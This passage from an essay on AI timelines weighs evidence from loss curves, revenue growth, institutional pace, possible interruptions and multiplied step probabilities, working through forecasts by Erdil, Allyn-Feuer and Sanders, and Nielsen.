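A less dramatic explanation for the faster fall in loss, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. On this view, the recent pace is temporary, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. Loss fell by about 0.07 in the slow years and 0.12 in the nine months or so since. Over the full four years, that averages 0.047 a year, which is twice the old pace but less than a third of the new one.

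The measurement could also be misleading. OpenAI's test sample is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Broader measures of ability show no matching break. METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, a difference that loss doesn't capture (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own falling loss curve and cautioned that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

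Other evidence of acceleration is open to similar doubts. In April, Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to models trained to reason before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore simply have adopted the same training method later. METR thinks AI itself caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

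As Thorstad argues, fast growth at one moment doesn't show that growth will stay fast through many rounds of self-improvement. The loss record therefore weakens the claim that AI has already begun to level off, but it doesn't show that AI never will. It also can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows what loss human-level AI would have.

### Erdil's economic case

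In 2023, Ege Erdil relied partly on Hofstadter's law to argue for a longer wait. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he instead estimated when AI would earn as much as all remote workers do. He put full automation of remote work about twenty years away, with a 30% chance within ten.

American workers who can do their jobs from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States has a quarter of the world's economy, which suggests about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely. He compared it with the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips. Buyers spent about $100 billion on those chips in 2024, so revenue has to grow 200-fold, or by 7.6 doublings, to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, that takes seven to eight years.

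Erdil doesn't expect growth to stay that fast. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then growth became ten times slower. If growth slows by the same proportion after each doubling, each doubling takes *q* times as long as the last, and *n* doublings take

(*qⁿ* − 1) ÷ (*q* − 1)

years, with one year for the first. A 30% slowdown means *q* = 1/0.7.

| Slowdown after each doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
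|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | 199 |

Erdil suggested about 30%, and wrote that any slowdown would lead to a wait of several decades. The table doesn't support this, because a 10% slowdown adds only about three years. Only the last row gives more than a century. NVIDIA's revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, but Erdil rejected a linear extrapolation as much too pessimistic.

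His argument also depended on AI not speeding up its own development enough to beat these trends. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in AI software would speed up tenfold for several months without much more computing power. He argued that research is messier than coding tests suggest and needs experiments and real-world data. Many software improvements also work only in very large models, so AI researchers couldn't find them without more chips.

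Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the last point but thinks it matters little. If a company measures its software progress by comparing results years apart, some of the apparent improvement comes from its larger computers. Davidson thinks companies measure progress every few months, too short a time for their computers to grow much, so larger computers account for little of the progress they measure.

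The point about data has more support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. AI researchers who only invented new designs would therefore miss most of the gains, though AI can also help select and write training data.

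### How Erdil's forecast has moved

| Forecast made | Wait | Year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 40 years | 2063 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 30 years | 2055 |
| 2025 essay | 20 years | 2045 |
| November 2026 | 13 years | 2040 |

Erdil gave the last date in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, along with a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the debate he was forecasting full automation, which may be harder to achieve than automating remote work, the subject of his earlier forecasts. Even so, his date moved 23 years closer in three years. In 2023 he had also given a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175 years, so the most prominent economic argument for a long wait now supports a wait of one or two decades.

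More recent revenue figures support the same conclusion. The leading AI companies' annualised revenue doubled about every four months between the start of 2025 and July 2026, reaching more than $100 billion. Revenue is also closer than chip spending to the value of the work AI does. It would again have to grow 200-fold to reach $20 trillion, which would take until early 2029 without a slowdown and until late 2037 with Erdil's 30% slowdown.

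Benjamin Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic caused much of the acceleration in revenue and may grow more slowly now that it has caught up with OpenAI. If revenue grew linearly from here, it would not reach $20 trillion until the 2090s.

### The pace of institutions

AI could also become very capable without changing society quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

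Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, finding drugs instantly would only cut the total from twelve years to eight. They treat this as a reason to redesign testing, perhaps with more computer simulation, rather than as a permanent limit.

Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, so this argument supports a delay of decades between advanced AI and a transformed society. It applies much less to research inside AI companies. There, Kapoor and his colleagues argue instead that AI can't yet do open-ended research. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. The test covered the agents of 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat it as models improve.

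The philosopher Dan Williams shares many of these doubts. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he argues that even the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction. He adds that sceptics have often been wrong about AI's abilities. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

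### Wars, bans and shrinking populations

An interruption could delay AI even if the research itself would have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that various events would push AGI past 2043, assuming the technical work was otherwise on track. They gave 30% to war, chiefly a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because the war or the sanctions that followed would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. They gave another 30% to regulation, 10% to a delay that AI itself causes, 10% to pandemics and 5% to economic depression. Together these leave

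0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

for no serious interruption.

Most interruptions would end within years or decades, because people would still have the published research and could rebuild the factories. If there is a one-in-five chance of a war that halts chip production for ten years, the expected delay is two years.

A deliberate slowdown is also possible. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law. Pachocki proposes a milder approach in which companies would agree on limits for a model's loss and other measures, and pass each limit only once they can better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures.

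If one country bans the development of advanced AI, the work can move elsewhere, and later governments can repeal the ban. For a ban to cause a delay of more than a century, nearly every country able to build advanced AI would have to enforce it for generations, even as the necessary computing probably became cheaper. Someone who expects this can add a long delay to their timeline, but on political grounds rather than because AI is hard to build.

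Robin Hanson argues that falling birth rates could interrupt growth for much longer. He expects them to eventually shrink the world's population and economy, and says innovation could almost stop for generations, until groups that still have many children become large enough to restart it. If women have 1.4 children on average, each generation is about two thirds the size of the last, and after three generations the population is 30% of its original size.

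But this would start slowly. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. A population that shrinks by a third each generation loses a little over 1% a year, while the number of AI papers has been growing by 11% a year as more people join the field. That growth can't continue forever, so Hanson's argument matters most if human-level AI still hasn't been built by late this century.

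How much Hanson's argument changes a forecast therefore depends on the forecast. The lognormal curve used earlier, with σ = 1 and a median wait of ten years, gives only a 4% chance that AI will take more than sixty years. The curve fitted to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a 26% chance of no high-level machine intelligence by 2086. In both cases, the argument makes the late part of the forecast later but barely moves the median.

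### Multiplying the chances of each step

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined interruptions with technical obstacles to get a very low probability. They entered their paper in a contest whose judges gave AGI a 10 to 45% chance by 2043. Their target was AI that does nearly all valuable work, at large scale, for no more than a person costs, which they put at $25 an hour. They divided this into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the others before it had succeeded:

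| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
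| Depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

The probabilities of the ten steps multiply to 0.4%, even though no step looks hopeless and the typical one has about a 58% chance. For an even chance overall, the typical step would need a 93% chance.

The lowest figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, while Erdil assumes 10¹⁵, at least 100,000 times fewer. A reader who prefers Erdil's figure might raise the chance of the cost step from 16% to 80%. If the same reader also thinks that AI will probably learn quickly, and doubles that step from 40% to 80%, the result is ten times as high:

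0.4% × (80 ÷ 16) × (80 ÷ 40) = 4%

Raising the chances for robots and for chips and power to 90% as well gives 12%, so reasonable people can get very different answers from the same list.

Critics of this method often object that the steps aren't independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and a 70% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 40% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true should give any one step a chance of 56.5%. Multiplying that by itself ten times gives 0.3%. But the correct answer is

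0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 18%

because success at the early steps would be strong evidence that AI is easy.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this and say they estimated each step on the assumption that earlier ones had succeeded. They assume, for example, that if AGI seemed near, companies would build chip factories much faster and war and regulation would become more likely. Multiplying the estimates is therefore valid if the conditional estimates are right. A critic has to argue that they didn't adjust enough, for instance that 60% is too low a probability for the robot step once cheap AI can learn any skill faster than a person.

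Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives too low a result if there is another way to reach the goal. If an alternative to the cost step had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of getting past that step would rise from 16% to 58%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept their steps general, and that their only firm assumption about technology is that AGI will run on silicon chips. They doubt that AI will rapidly speed up progress in hardware, but if AI does much of the research on chips, robots and algorithms, several of their steps become easier at the same time.

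Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider AGI likely eventually and give it a much higher chance after 2043. So even if their 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043 is right, it doesn't imply a wait of more than a century.

The physicist Michael Nielsen used fewer steps and a longer period. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he multiplies the chance of human-level AI within a hundred years, the chance that it then rapidly improves itself, and the chance that this transforms the world. He thinks nobody understands intelligence well enough to be very confident about any of them, so he gives each a range:

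| | Human-level AI | Rapid self-improvement | Transformation | Singularity within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest reasonable range | 10 to 90% | 10 to 90% | 20 to 90% | 0.2 to 73% |
| Moderate range | 20 to 80% | 20 to 80% | 30 to 80% | 1 to 51% |

A reader objected that the answer depends on how many steps Nielsen lists. Nielsen replied that splitting a step in two changes nothing, because the chances of the two parts must multiply to the chance of the original step. That is mathematically correct, but the reader was worried about how people choose the numbers. If someone splits the last step and gives each half a range of 20 to 90%, the range for the whole step becomes 4 to 81%, although nothing about the world has changed.

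Nielsen's moderate range leaves at least a 49% chance of no singularity within a century, more than most of the other arguments in this section can justify. But he wrote before 2011 and based his ranges on how little people knew. Someone who now gives human-level AI a 90% chance within a century, and keeps his moderate ranges for the other two steps, gets a 5 to 58% chance of a singularity in that time. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether human-level AI would lead to a singularity at all, and multiplying the years until it arrives doesn't account for that.
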